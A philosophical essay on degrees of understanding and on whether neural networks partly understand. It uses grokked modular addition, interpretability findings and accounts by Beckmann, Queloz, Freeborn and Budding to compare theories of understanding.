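Here i and j are people and φ is the statement. Suppose φ is "most coasts have two high tides a day". Ana and Ben both know this, but only Ben can explain it, so he understands why it is true better than Ana does. Now suppose φ is "the largest tides come near new and full moon". Ana knows this but cannot explain it, and Ben does not know it. Both have degree 0, so neither understands why it is true better than the other.

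The logic expresses degrees of understanding as numbers, so any two people who know a statement can be compared. But one explanation may be more detailed while another covers a wider range of circumstances. Wei lets whoever applies the logic decide what makes one standard stronger than another, so they would have to resolve such conflicts first.

### Full understanding of a part

A sceptic could say that partial understanding is really full understanding of a part. On this view, Ben fully understands why there are two tides a day and does not understand the rest, rather than half understanding the tides as a whole. A degree of understanding would only summarise a list of yes-or-no answers about which parts someone understands.

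This works well for differences in breadth, where the list is also more useful than a number. Connections between facts are harder to handle, because two people can know the same facts about every part of a subject while only one sees how the parts fit together. The sceptic can reply by adding each connection to the list, as the table does for Ben's explanation.

That reply works less well for Baumberger's two climate scientists. They use the same model of the same subject, but one is better at predicting what would happen if the model were different. The sceptic could divide this ability into questions that each scientist can or cannot answer. But the better scientist may also answer the same questions more accurately or with more reliable judgement, and these differences come in degrees.

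The word "fully" is also a problem. Ben probably couldn't tell a physicist how the shape of a coast affects the timing of its two high tides. To say that he fully understands even this part, the sceptic needs either a threshold for full understanding or parts so small that nobody could understand them any better. Partial understanding sometimes consists of understanding only certain parts, but there is little reason to think it always does.

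### Does grasping require conscious experience?

*The Role of Consciousness in Grasping and Understanding* (Bourget, 2015) describes a smoker who has known all about the dangers of smoking for years but quits only after a colleague who smokes gets lung cancer. She has learned nothing new about the risks, but she now grasps them. Bourget argues that grasping is best explained by phenomenal consciousness, meaning what it is like to have an experience.

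Bourget, in *A Phenomenal Theory of Grasping and Understanding*, adds the case of Tara, a twelve-year-old who reads that the Sun's volume is 1.3 million times the Earth's. She believes this and can reason about it well, but she grasps it better after seeing a scale drawing. Her ability to draw conclusions from the fact seems to improve very little, so that ability alone doesn't easily explain her better grasp. McSweeney, in *Why Mary Left Her Room*, also argues that grasping is a matter of experience rather than inference.

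Other cases favour the view that grasping is an ability. The most obvious change in Jane is that her knowledge now affects her decisions. Bourget also describes a philosophy student who, after years of training, can see that a complicated claim is true. He acknowledges that it is not obvious what changes in her conscious experience. Even Tara may gain an ability from the drawing, such as recognising at a glance that another picture has the wrong proportions.

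Baumberger identifies grasp with abilities partly so that a research group, or a scientist working with a computer, can count as understanding something. These abilities may depend on some mental state, but it doesn't follow that the state is the grasping. Bachmann points out that in everyday cases people grasp things in a fraction of a second without consciously thinking about them. This is a weaker objection to Bourget, because the result could be a conscious experience even if the process that led to it was unconscious.

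The two sides partly disagree about what "grasping" refers to. Bourget uses the word for a purely mental state that does not depend on truth or justification, while Baumberger wants a concept that helps explain what science achieves. If Bourget is right, a being without experiences could use an accurate and well-supported theory to solve problems without grasping any of it.

### What looking inside can settle

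These accounts require different kinds of evidence:

| What the judge wants to know | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Which facts the system represents | Mostly internal: probes, and tests of whether the system uses what they find |
| Whether the facts are connected | Internal changes and their effects on behaviour |
| How well the system can use a theory | Performance on new problems |
| Whether it is committed to the theory | Whether it relies on the theory when a relevant question arises |
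| Whether the theory answers to the facts | A comparison between the theory and the world |
| Whether its acceptance is justified | Its reasons, and how it arrived at the theory |
| Whether it understands well enough | The purposes of the person judging |
| Whether it has a conscious grasp | No agreed test |

A researcher could help test whether a system has connected its facts about the tides by swapping its representation of two bulges for a representation of one. If it has connected them, it should then predict one high tide a day. Internal evidence can also help show whether a system calculated a correct answer or remembered it. But the system still needs to perform well on a wide range of new problems, because a probe can find information that doesn't affect the system's answers.

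Justification can depend on things outside the system. Kelp imagines a political scientist who has studied a recent event, and a brain in a vat with the same experiences and beliefs. The vat's world contains no other people, so the event never happened there. On Kelp's account, the scientist understands the event better, even though inspecting every experience and belief in both minds would reveal no difference.

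## Whether AI systems partly understand

Several philosophers have recently written accounts of understanding for neural networks that tie it to what researchers find inside a network. On most of these accounts, a network can understand something to a degree, or in only one respect. A small network that learned to add is a useful example for comparing the accounts, because researchers know in unusual detail how its internals changed during training.

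### From memorised sums to rotations

Modular addition wraps around like a clock, so on a 12-hour clock 9 + 5 is 2. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, which allows 12,769 sums, and withheld some of the sums for testing. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025), the network soon got every training sum right. Like Sivasankar's multiplication networks, it grokked later, and its accuracy on the withheld sums shot up to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data.

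By then the network was doing trigonometry. It places each number on a circle, so that a has the angle A = 2πka/113 for some frequency k, and stores the cosine and sine of that angle. It then combines the two numbers with the angle-addition formulas:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

A full turn leaves a cosine unchanged, so the remainder takes care of itself. For 55 + 71, the rotation covers 126 steps, passes the starting point once and stops at 13. In simplified form, the network then scores every possible answer c:

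score(c) = the sum, over frequencies k, of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

The score is highest when c is the correct remainder. A single frequency makes a poor calculator, though, because a cosine is almost flat near its peak. The trained network combined five frequencies, but two are enough to show why this helps. These are the scores for 55 + 71 with frequencies 1 and 40:

| Answer | k = 1 | k = 40 | Total |
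|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (correct) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2.000 |
| 14 | 0.998 | −0.608 | 0.391 |
| 16 | 0.986 | 0.925 | 1.911 |
| 61 | −0.890 | 0.998 | 0.108 |

With either frequency alone, the correct answer leads the best wrong answer by 0.0015. Using both widens the lead to 0.089, more than fifty times as large.

The network grokked only when training included weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights, which favours compact solutions. To follow the change, the researchers took copies of the network from different points in training and tested each one with the trigonometric circuit disabled, then with everything except the circuit disabled. They found three phases. The network first memorised the training sums. It then formed the circuit, a general method for addition, but kept the memorised answers and still failed at sums it had not seen. Accuracy on those sums jumped only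 in the last phase, when weight decay removed the memorised answers.

### Concepts, facts and principles

Beckmann and Queloz start from the idea that to understand something is to grasp how its parts connect, which is also central to Kelp's account. They distinguish three kinds of understanding by what the network connects:

| Kind | What the network connects | Internal evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Different appearances of the same thing | A feature that responds to all of them, responds most strongly to nothing else, and affects behaviour |
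| State of the world | Features that go together in reality | Weights through which one feature activates another, or a representation that keeps up with changes |
| Principled | Many facts that follow from one rule | A circuit that computes the answers, including answers to new cases |

Their main example of the first kind is a feature that Anthropic researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet. It responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. A feature for famous landmarks in general would do that too, so the researchers also checked that this feature reached its highest values only for this bridge. Then they fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum. When the model was asked about its physical form, it replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

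The evidence for the second kind is a link between features. When the feature for the bridge is active, weights in an MLP layer can activate a feature for San Francisco. These links are fixed once training ends, whereas Othello-GPT's representation of the board changes with every move.

The modular addition circuit is Beckmann and Queloz's clearest case of principled understanding. Many transformers contain a circuit called an induction head, which completes repeated patterns. If a text has mentioned "Michael Jordan" and "Michael" comes up again, the circuit makes "Jordan" more likely. This procedure is general, since it works just as well on random tokens, but they say it falls short of principled understanding because it does not connect any facts.

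They present the three kinds as a hierarchy with principles at the top. The kinds are more useful as a list of things to look for, one task at a time. The hierarchy can't rank how much systems understand overall, because a tiny network that can only add modulo 113 reaches the top level.

### Tracking a real pattern

Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, offers a single definition that allows for degrees. A system understands some property of a target, such as which remainder is correct for each sum, if it meets four conditions:

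- It contains an internal model that is good enough for the purpose.
- The model tracks the property without memorising it.
- Stable "bridge principles" connect the model to the target.
- The system can use the model to derive the property, at least approximately.

Bridge principles determine what the network's numbers stand for. In modular addition, they include the convention that a certain token means 55 and the rule that the highest-scoring output is the answer. Freeborn requires them to be fixed in advance and to run automatically, so that an observer can't invent a favorable interpretation afterwards. The thing that understands is therefore usually the whole working system, including its input and output processing, and not the network alone.

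To separate tracking from memorising, Freeborn uses description length. A hypothesis H captures a real pattern in data D only if

L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D)

where L(H) is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis, L(D | H) is the number needed to fill in what it leaves open, and L(D) is the cost of listing the data outright. A table of memorised sums saves nothing, because it grows with every sum. The trigonometric rule stays the same length. Compression can also latch on to the wrong pattern, such as the background of a photograph, so Freeborn adds a second test: predictions should survive changes that make no difference to the property. Understanding increases with the amount of compression and with the range of changes that the predictions survive.

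Whether a system understands something can depend on what counts as part of the system, as one of Freeborn's own experiments shows. A small network learned a function of points in space that equals zero on the surface of a torus, the shape of a ring doughnut. No training example referred to holes, but the surface the network learned had exactly one. Freeborn concludes that the system has a structural understanding of this property. However, separate software extracted the surface and counted the hole. Freeborn includes this software in the system in one place, but calls it the investigator's tool in another. If it is only a tool, the fourth condition seems unmet, because nothing in the system works out how many holes there are.

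Another experiment used Tycho Brahe's sixteenth-century observations of Mars. One version of the system fitted curves to the planet's position in the sky, which reproduced the observations but gave no orbit. The other version had to fit an ellipse, and it estimated the orbit's eccentricity (its departure from a circle) at 0.096, close to the modern value of 0.093. Freeborn admits that the second version owes much of its success to the person who built in the ellipse.

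Freeborn concludes that deep learning systems often understand, but in a "fractured" way. Their internal variables rarely match the natural ones for the subject, they seldom derive a regularity from anything more basic, and their successes come from many local patterns that have little in common. Freeborn borrows the word "monstrous" for a theory whose parts do not support one another. The addition network was monstrous in roughly this sense before grokking, because its correct answer to 55 + 71 was no reason to trust it on 56 + 71. After grokking, the same circuit produced both answers.

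Freeborn leaves language models for separate treatment because they raise two questions that people often confuse. One is whether a model understands human language. The other is whether understanding language gives it any understanding of the world that the language describes. The two questions would require different bridge principles and different evidence. Freeborn mentions arithmetic in language models as a possible case of fracture, but the main argument rests on narrower systems with well-defined targets.

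### Between obeying a rule and storing it

Saying that a network knows a rule claims less than saying that it understands. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) argues that language models can have tacit knowledge of a rule, which requires more than behaving as the rule describes but less than storing a statement of it. If a network sorts pictures of cats and dogs correctly, its behaviour may fit the rules "pointy ears mean cat" and "slit pupils mean cat" equally well. New pictures could show which rule fits better, but not what inside the network produces the behaviour. The network has tacit knowledge of a rule only if the rule describes an internal structure that produces the behaviour.

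The idea comes from the philosopher Martin Davies, who in 1990 set three constraints on tacit knowledge: semantic description, syntactic structure and causal systematicity. Davies thought neural networks failed to meet them. Budding argues that transformers can, and that early evidence suggests some do. In one experiment, researchers edited a language model's internal representation of where the Eiffel Tower stands, changing Paris to Berlin. The model then also generated text in which a person walking to the tower would pass the Brandenburg Gate. If the model had memorised a separate answer for each question, the edit would not have changed its answers in this way.

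Budding reserves "explicit" for rules stored as statements, so content that a linear probe can easily decode may still be tacit in this sense. Some philosophers also doubt that tacit knowledge is knowledge, since knowing the capital of France seems to require a concept of France. Whether or not it counts as knowledge, the account gives a reason to say that a rule belongs to the network and not just to the person describing it. The account is less informative about how well the network understands the rule's subject.

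### Many mechanisms at once

Large models are messier than the addition network. In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) argue that people wrongly expect understanding to be located in one part of a system. They call language models "polyphonic" because many mechanisms of uneven quality contribute to each output.

When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one pathway estimates that the sum is near 92 and another computes the last digit, 5. Neither is enough, but together they give 95. Someone who found only the rough estimate might conclude that the model was guessing. A model can also have several complete mechanisms for one task. Researchers searched GPT-2 twenty times for a small set of connections that could do a task by itself, and found multiple sets with little overlap. So if a known circuit is inactive, another may be doing the same task.

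Queloz and Beckmann define understanding in terms of "sound circuitry", internal machinery that matches the parts of a subject relevant to a task and would reliably give correct answers if it controlled the output. Under their definition, a model understands what it is doing in a particular case if it has such machinery, the case activates the machinery, the model applies it correctly, and the machinery determines the output. They grade understanding by its depth, which is how accurate and general the machinery is, and its hold, which is how reliably the model uses it.

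A transformer trained on taxi routes in Manhattan shows that the two can differ. It nearly always produced legal turns, but it did much worse when researchers forced the taxi into detours, and some of its routes implied impossible streets. The researchers concluded that it had not recovered the true street map. Beckmann, Queloz and a colleague later extracted an accurate map from its activations. They traced the errors to the mechanism that locates the taxi on the map, which became unreliable on detours and on trips twice as long as those in training. The map gives the model some depth of understanding, but the model's hold on the map is weak outside familiar routes.

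Queloz and Beckmann dislike Freeborn's word "fractured" because it suggests that something whole has broken. Several mechanisms can make a model more accurate and provide backups when one fails. Freeborn would also give credit to a group of mechanisms that generalised well, but measures networks against an ideal of unity, in which a few principles explain many cases. Queloz and Beckmann care mainly about whether the combined result deserves trust.

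Queloz and Beckmann also respond to people who would stop using the word "understand" for AI and talk only about statistics or matrix multiplication. A description of the matrix multiplications doesn't help a doctor decide whether to trust a model's diagnosis, because they are there whether the diagnosis is good or absurd. The doctor could instead ask whether the model's "pattern-matching" follows the causes of the disease or holds up in unfamiliar cases, but those are the questions that theories of understanding address. Queloz and Beckmann conclude that anyone who tries to do without the concept ends up reintroducing it under another name.

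Researchers can sometimes tell whether a model's medical suggestion depends on a diagnosis or only on which words tend to occur together. Given the symptoms of a pregnant patient, Claude 3.5 Haiku suggested asking about visual disturbances. Its activations included features for preeclampsia, a disorder of pregnancy that the prompt had not named. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits an alternative diagnosis. The first suggestion therefore depended on the diagnosis of preeclampsia.

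The argument is convincing about the need to distinguish between kinds of mechanism, but less so about the word "understanding". A critic could accept everything about sound circuitry, depth and hold, and still avoid the word because many people take it to imply a conscious mind. Queloz and Beckmann would say that this critic has already conceded the point, but settling that disagreement would not change any prediction about the model.

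### One network at three stages

The accounts differ most over the middle phase of the addition network's training. Budding does not discuss this network, and Beckmann and Queloz do not grade it phase by phase in either paper, so some entries in this table apply their criteria to a new case.

| Account | Only memorised answers | Circuit and memorised answers together | Circuit after the clean-up |
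|---|---|---|---|
| Beckmann and Queloz | No principled understanding | Unclear, as the circuit exists but new sums still fail | Principled understanding |
| Freeborn | Close to none | Some real structure, but poor predictions | A high degree, for this task |
| Budding | Fits the rule on training sums only | Possibly tacit knowledge, if the circuit affects the output | A strong candidate for tacit knowledge |
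| Queloz and Beckmann | No depth | Depth with little hold | Depth with a firm hold |

An examiner who saw only the network's answers would give it low marks in the first two phases and then report a sudden breakthrough, even though the change inside the network was gradual. The distinction between depth and hold describes the middle phase best, because the network already has a correct method but that method does not yet control its answers.

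Freeborn trained a similar network on 60% of the sums and examined its scores with a Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern into waves. After grokking, the scores were concentrated in a few waves, as one would expect from a compact rule that depends only on a + b. This supports the claim that the network had stopped relying on a table. It doesn't show that the network grasps arithmetic in general, and Freeborn doesn't claim that it does.

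### Patchy performance

Mancoridis and colleagues (2025) use the term "Potemkin understanding" for cases in which a model seems to grasp a concept but cannot apply it, after the fake villages that a Russian minister is said to have built to impress Catherine the Great. In an example that Queloz and Beckmann retell, GPT-4o correctly explained that the first and third lines rhyme in an ABAB rhyme scheme. But when it had to complete a poem whose first line ended in "out", it ended the third line with "soft". When asked, it correctly said that the two words don't rhyme.

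Mancoridis and colleagues interpret this as an illusion of understanding. Queloz and Beckmann reply that the model had some understanding, since it could state the rule and spot the mistake. Nobody can tell from the model's output whether the mechanism for writing the rhyme was missing, inactive, misapplied or overruled. The example is good evidence that a language model's explanations can fail to match what it does, but it is compatible with both interpretations. The same mismatch occurs in arithmetic. When asked how it added 36 and 59, Claude described carrying the one, as schools teach, but it had reached the answer a different way.

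In people, these abilities usually go together, so teachers can use an explanation as evidence of skill. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, makes a related contrast between human understanding, which tends to build up smoothly from beginner to expert, and the "jagged" abilities of AI. For example, systems that solve research-level mathematics problems have also stated that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and a single overall grade would hide this unevenness.

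Good performance can also hide patchy understanding. One version of GPT-2 classified film reviews as positive or negative quite reliably, but it relied partly on the names of actors that happened to go with good or bad reviews in its training data. Replacing a name often reversed the classification. Kumar and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that ordinary training can split one ability into separate, redundant fragments and entangle them with unrelated abilities. They call the result a fractured entangled representation. The network's outputs may be excellent, but it becomes harder to adapt because changing one ability can disturb another. Freeborn cites Kumar and colleagues in support of the fractured understanding hypothesis.

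### What the sceptics deny

Some sceptics think no improvement of this kind would amount to understanding. Their arguments have different targets, and evidence from inside a network counters some of them better than others.

The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that imitates intelligence by looking up stored replies in an enormous table. If language models worked like that, good answers would not be evidence of understanding. Researchers can test for this by examining a network's internals, which is how they found that the addition network began by working much like such a table and ended up working differently. Language models do store some text word for word, so particular answers may still be looked up.

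John Searle's Chinese room argument (1980) is harder to answer in this way. An English speaker sits in a room and follows a rule-book that pairs Chinese inputs with Chinese outputs. The replies are good, but Searle says the person does not understand Chinese. A common response is that the whole system, including the book, understands Chinese. Freeborn's definition is compatible with this response because it allows the parts of a model to be spread over people, files and procedures.

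Finding a better algorithm does not refute Searle, however, because his objection applies to any rule-following, whether the rules form a crude table or an elegant circuit. The rule-book could contain the trigonometric method for addition, and someone could follow it without knowing that the symbols stand for numbers. Freeborn avoids the objection by using a less demanding definition of understanding, which leaves out conscious awareness and is not meant to capture the word's ordinary meaning. A network could therefore meet Freeborn's conditions and fail Searle's, and no experiment on its activations would settle which conditions matter.

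Emily Bender and Alexander Koller raised a different objection in 2020. They argued that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning, because meaning links words to something outside the text. Nguyen describes similar views, which hold that internal representations gain meaning only through perception, action or reference to things beyond language.

Othello-GPT is a partial reply to this objection, since it learned to track the board from lists of moves alone. But under the rules of Othello, the moves completely determine the board, and every move names one square. Most words have no such simple relation to the world. The Golden Gate Bridge feature is a slightly stronger reply because it responds to both text and photographs, though a critic may say that a photograph is just another input. Beckmann and Queloz add that training can give an internal state the function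 of representing something, much as natural selection gives organs their functions. The state can then be wrong, for instance if it becomes active for a different bridge. This possibility of error resembles Harding's third criterion. The argument from function answers the objection only for people who think that functions can determine meaning.

Nguyen suggests that people who argue over whether AI understands often disagree more about the criteria for understanding than about the evidence. Some look for competent behaviour, some for the right internal organisation and others for contact with the world. A model could meet the first criterion, partly meet the second and fail the third.

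### From "represented" to "understood"

If a probe shows that a network represents something very explicitly, it does not follow that the network partly understands it. In the addition network, for example, the output step is a linear reader, so the right answer to a training sum is equally explicit in the last activation whether the network has memorised it or calculated it.

Beckmann and Queloz discuss another version of the problem. A climate model may have no variable for the jet stream, but someone with the right background knowledge could find the jet stream in its output. Nobody would say that the climate model understands jet streams. A sceptic can therefore ask why decoding a board from Othello-GPT should show that Othello-GPT understands the board.

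They give three replies. The first is that linear probes can read the board, so the information is in a convenient form, but so were the memorised sums. The second is that the directions for neighbouring squares lie near one another, so together they resemble the grid of the board. This evidence is tentative, because earlier researchers found traces of the same structure with probes trained on random projections of the moves, and nobody has shown that Othello-GPT uses the arrangement. The third reply is the strongest, and the jet stream example contains nothing comparable. When researchers changed the represented board, the network chose moves that were legal on the new board, even for positions that could never occur in a real game.

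Even when we know that a network uses a representation, we may not know what it represents. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the vehicle of a representation, such as a direction in the activations, from its content, which is what it represents. A probe can locate the vehicle, but deciding whether the content is "cat", "cat-shaped thing" or "the sort of text in which the word 'cat' comes next" requires a theory of what gives representations their content, and philosophers have not agreed on one. If the content is only a fact about text, the network may understand something about text without understanding anything about cats.

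Explicit representation is therefore not enough for partial understanding, and it isn't always necessary, because some rules are tacit. The addition circuit, for example, represents numbers as angles, but no direction in its activations needs to represent the angle-addition formula. Explicitness does help show which parts of the network could use some content. A concept in Claude's J-space can affect answers to many different questions, which makes it a better candidate for something the model understands than content used by only one routine. Showing that the model partly understands the concept also requires evidence that it has effects and connects with related content, and that those connections still work in new cases.

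### What a graded claim predicts

The statement "this model partly understands addition" predicts very little, because it fits any score above 0% and below 100%. It becomes testable when it specifies the task, the range of cases, and whether the limit is in depth or hold.

Consider two imaginary models that each get 60% of addition problems right. Model A has a general method that wins out over a bad shortcut 60% of the time, at random, on every problem. Model B has a narrow method that always works on 60% of the problems and never on the others. Someone who uses a pass mark of 50% will say that both understand addition, and someone who uses 80% will say that neither does. The graded description makes different predictions for each model:

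| Test | Model A: deep, weak hold | Model B: shallow, firm hold |
|---|---|---|
| Ask each problem once | 60% right | 60% right |
| Count the problems it gets right five times out of five | 8% | 60% |
| Suppress the competing shortcut | Large improvement | No improvement |
| Look for a pattern in the errors | Errors on every kind of problem | Errors on certain kinds only |

The 8% is 0.6 to the fifth power, which assumes that the attempts are independent. Real models will fall between the two, but the tests are practical. In a study that Queloz and Beckmann describe, language models failed at balancing parentheses because unreliable mechanisms outweighed more reliable ones. Strengthening the reliable ones raised accuracy from about zero to nearly 100%, so the models already had a way to balance parentheses.

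The remedies also differ. Model A needs better control over a method it already has, which extra training after the main run might provide, and room to write out intermediate steps could also help. Model B needs to learn something new. The addition network allows a similar test in the middle phase of its training. If its general circuit already works but the memorised answers outweigh its output, disabling the memorised answers should improve the network's performance on new sums before the sudden jump. Someone who concluded from the low test score that the network "does not understand" would have no reason to expect this improvement.

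Model B's partial understanding could be described as a list of parts it fully understands. That description would not suit Model A, whose success varies between attempts at the same problem. A list for Model A would have to include how often the method prevails, which is a matter of degree.
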